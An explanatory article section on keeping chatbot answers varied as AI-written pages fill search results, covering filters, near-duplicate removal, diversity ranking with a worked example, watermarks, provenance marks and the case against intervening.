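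The filter would also remove harmless pages, such as a sportswriter's original list that Claude had tidied. Druck and Smith found in their experiment that only self-authored references had extra influence, and suggest that a company might detect these directly by comparing a page with its chatbot's own answers. But the writer of a matching page could have reached the same conclusion independently, so filtering this way would tend to remove pages that agree with the chatbot, even when it is right.

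Yu and colleagues propose checking pages before they enter the index, using a filter that would flag fluent text that gives few sources for its claims. They also suggest tracking the behaviour of AI agents that publish automatically, to identify those that regularly post inaccurate text. They tested neither idea. The filter could wrongly flag personal essays and reviews, which are a major source of independent opinion but are often fluent and rarely cite anything.

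### Removing near-duplicates and ranking for variety

Druck and Smith also suggest removing near-duplicates from the search results. If ten sites publish slightly different versions of one chatbot answer, the model would then read only one of them, though a single article could still have too much influence.

The system also needs a rule for what counts as a duplicate. If it compares wording, it keeps two articles that give the same list in different words, but if it compares conclusions, it may discard independent opinions. Suppose six sportswriters pick Jordan and four pick James, each for their own reasons. If the system keeps one article for each player, a 60–40 split looks even.

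Ranking for variety is less drastic because it lowers a similar page's score instead of removing the page. One common method chooses the most relevant page first, then lowers each remaining page's score according to its similarity to the pages already chosen. Suppose two Jordan articles have relevance scores of 0.90 and 0.85, and a James article has 0.70. The system picks the first Jordan article, then subtracts half of each remaining article's similarity to it. The second Jordan article has a similarity of 0.9, so its score drops to 0.40. The James article has a similarity of 0.4, so its score drops only to 0.50 and it takes second place.

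*What and Whose Knowledge?* offers indirect evidence that more varied search results lead to more varied answers. Retrieval increased the variety of answers most for general topics and for topics about some countries, including the United States. Across 12 countries and the general topics, this increase correlated at 0.73 with the variety of the search results. The researchers searched from the US, which probably turned up less about other countries. A chatbot might therefore give more varied answers about Ethiopia if it also searched from there and in local languages. The study tested a single round of retrieval, so it doesn't show whether the variety would last in a loop.

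As Druck and Smith note, ranking for variety works only if varied and relevant pages exist. If every article about a new phone repeats the same chatbot answer, reordering them does not add variety.

### Watermarks and provenance marks

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. In one common design, the software secretly divides the vocabulary in half at each step and makes the model slightly more likely to pick from one half. In 200 tokens of ordinary text, about 100 would come from the favoured half. A count of 140 would be more than five standard deviations above that, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

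Unlike ordinary detectors, a watermark could let a company recognise the pattern in its own model's text and exclude only that text, while keeping AI-written pages from other sources. But rewriting the text removes the pattern, and people who run an open model on their own computers can leave the watermark out.

Provenance marks are labels or records of how a page was made. They depend on cooperation, and site owners rarely disclose that they use AI. Yu and colleagues add that both kinds of mark apply to one document at a time, whereas the problem in their experiment came from many synthetic pages together. Even if every page carried an accurate label, the top ten results could all derive from the same few sources. The researchers suggest ranking pages by origin and accuracy as well as relevance, but they haven't tested such a ranking.

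### Asking for minority views

A company could instruct its chatbot to include less common answers. Peterson gives the example of someone who asks what causes inflation. "Monetary policy" is a defensible answer, but it leaves out the other main schools of economic thought. Druck and Smith saw collapse with nearly every prompt they tried, though none was designed to prevent it.

The most useful instruction would probably be to report the balance of opinion among sources. If an answer says that six of ten sources favour Jordan and four favour James, an article based on it preserves that split for the next model. An answer that adds only that "some prefer James" loses the proportions, and one that gives every view equal space overstates the minority.

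This works only while the retrieved pages contain some disagreement. Once they all agree, the model would have to recall other views from its training, which Druck and Smith also suggest as a fallback. On today's web, relying on recall would usually make answers less varied, since models give fewer distinct claims from memory than with retrieval. It would help only once the pages had become more uniform than the model's memory. A model that has to produce a minority view might also invent one.

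### The case against intervening

Some agreement is correct, so Druck and Smith left factual questions out of their simulations. They acknowledge that real consensus can be hard to tell from collapse. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) goes further and argues that uniform output is not a problem in itself. On this view, the harm comes when a few models become people's main source of knowledge, because the models' owners then have great influence over what people know and which issues seem important.

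Accuracy can also hold up as sources become less varied, as it did in Yu and colleagues' experiment when synthetic pages filled most of the top results. In their test with deliberately false pages, those pages took up to 24% of the top ten places in BM25's rankings but never accounted for more than 0.5% of the answering model's citations. Accuracy still fell from 68.2% to 65.6%.

Ranking for variety could make such errors more common. A page with a false date differs from all the pages with the right one, so a rule that favors different pages would tend to rank it higher. Suppose 18 of 20 pages give the correct date and the other two each give a different wrong one. A chatbot that reads one page for each date would retrieve two wrong dates and one right one.

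Mistakes can also raise measured variety. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, small models made more varied claims than medium-sized ones, and large models made less varied claims. The measure doesn't account for whether claims are true, so some of the small models' extra variety may be errors. A company that switched to a small model for more varied answers could get less accurate ones.

These objections are strongest for questions with a known answer. They have little bearing on questions about the best restaurants or the causes of inflation, where accuracy scores can't show whether a reasonable view has disappeared. A search system could rank for variety only on open questions, but it would have to classify each question first, and many questions are partly settled and partly open. Someone who asks about the best treatment for back pain needs to know which treatments work and to get a fair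 account of where doctors disagree.

Even on a factual question, ten pages that agree are much weaker evidence if they all come from one chatbot answer. A system that traced pages to their sources could count those ten as one without favouring pages that disagree.
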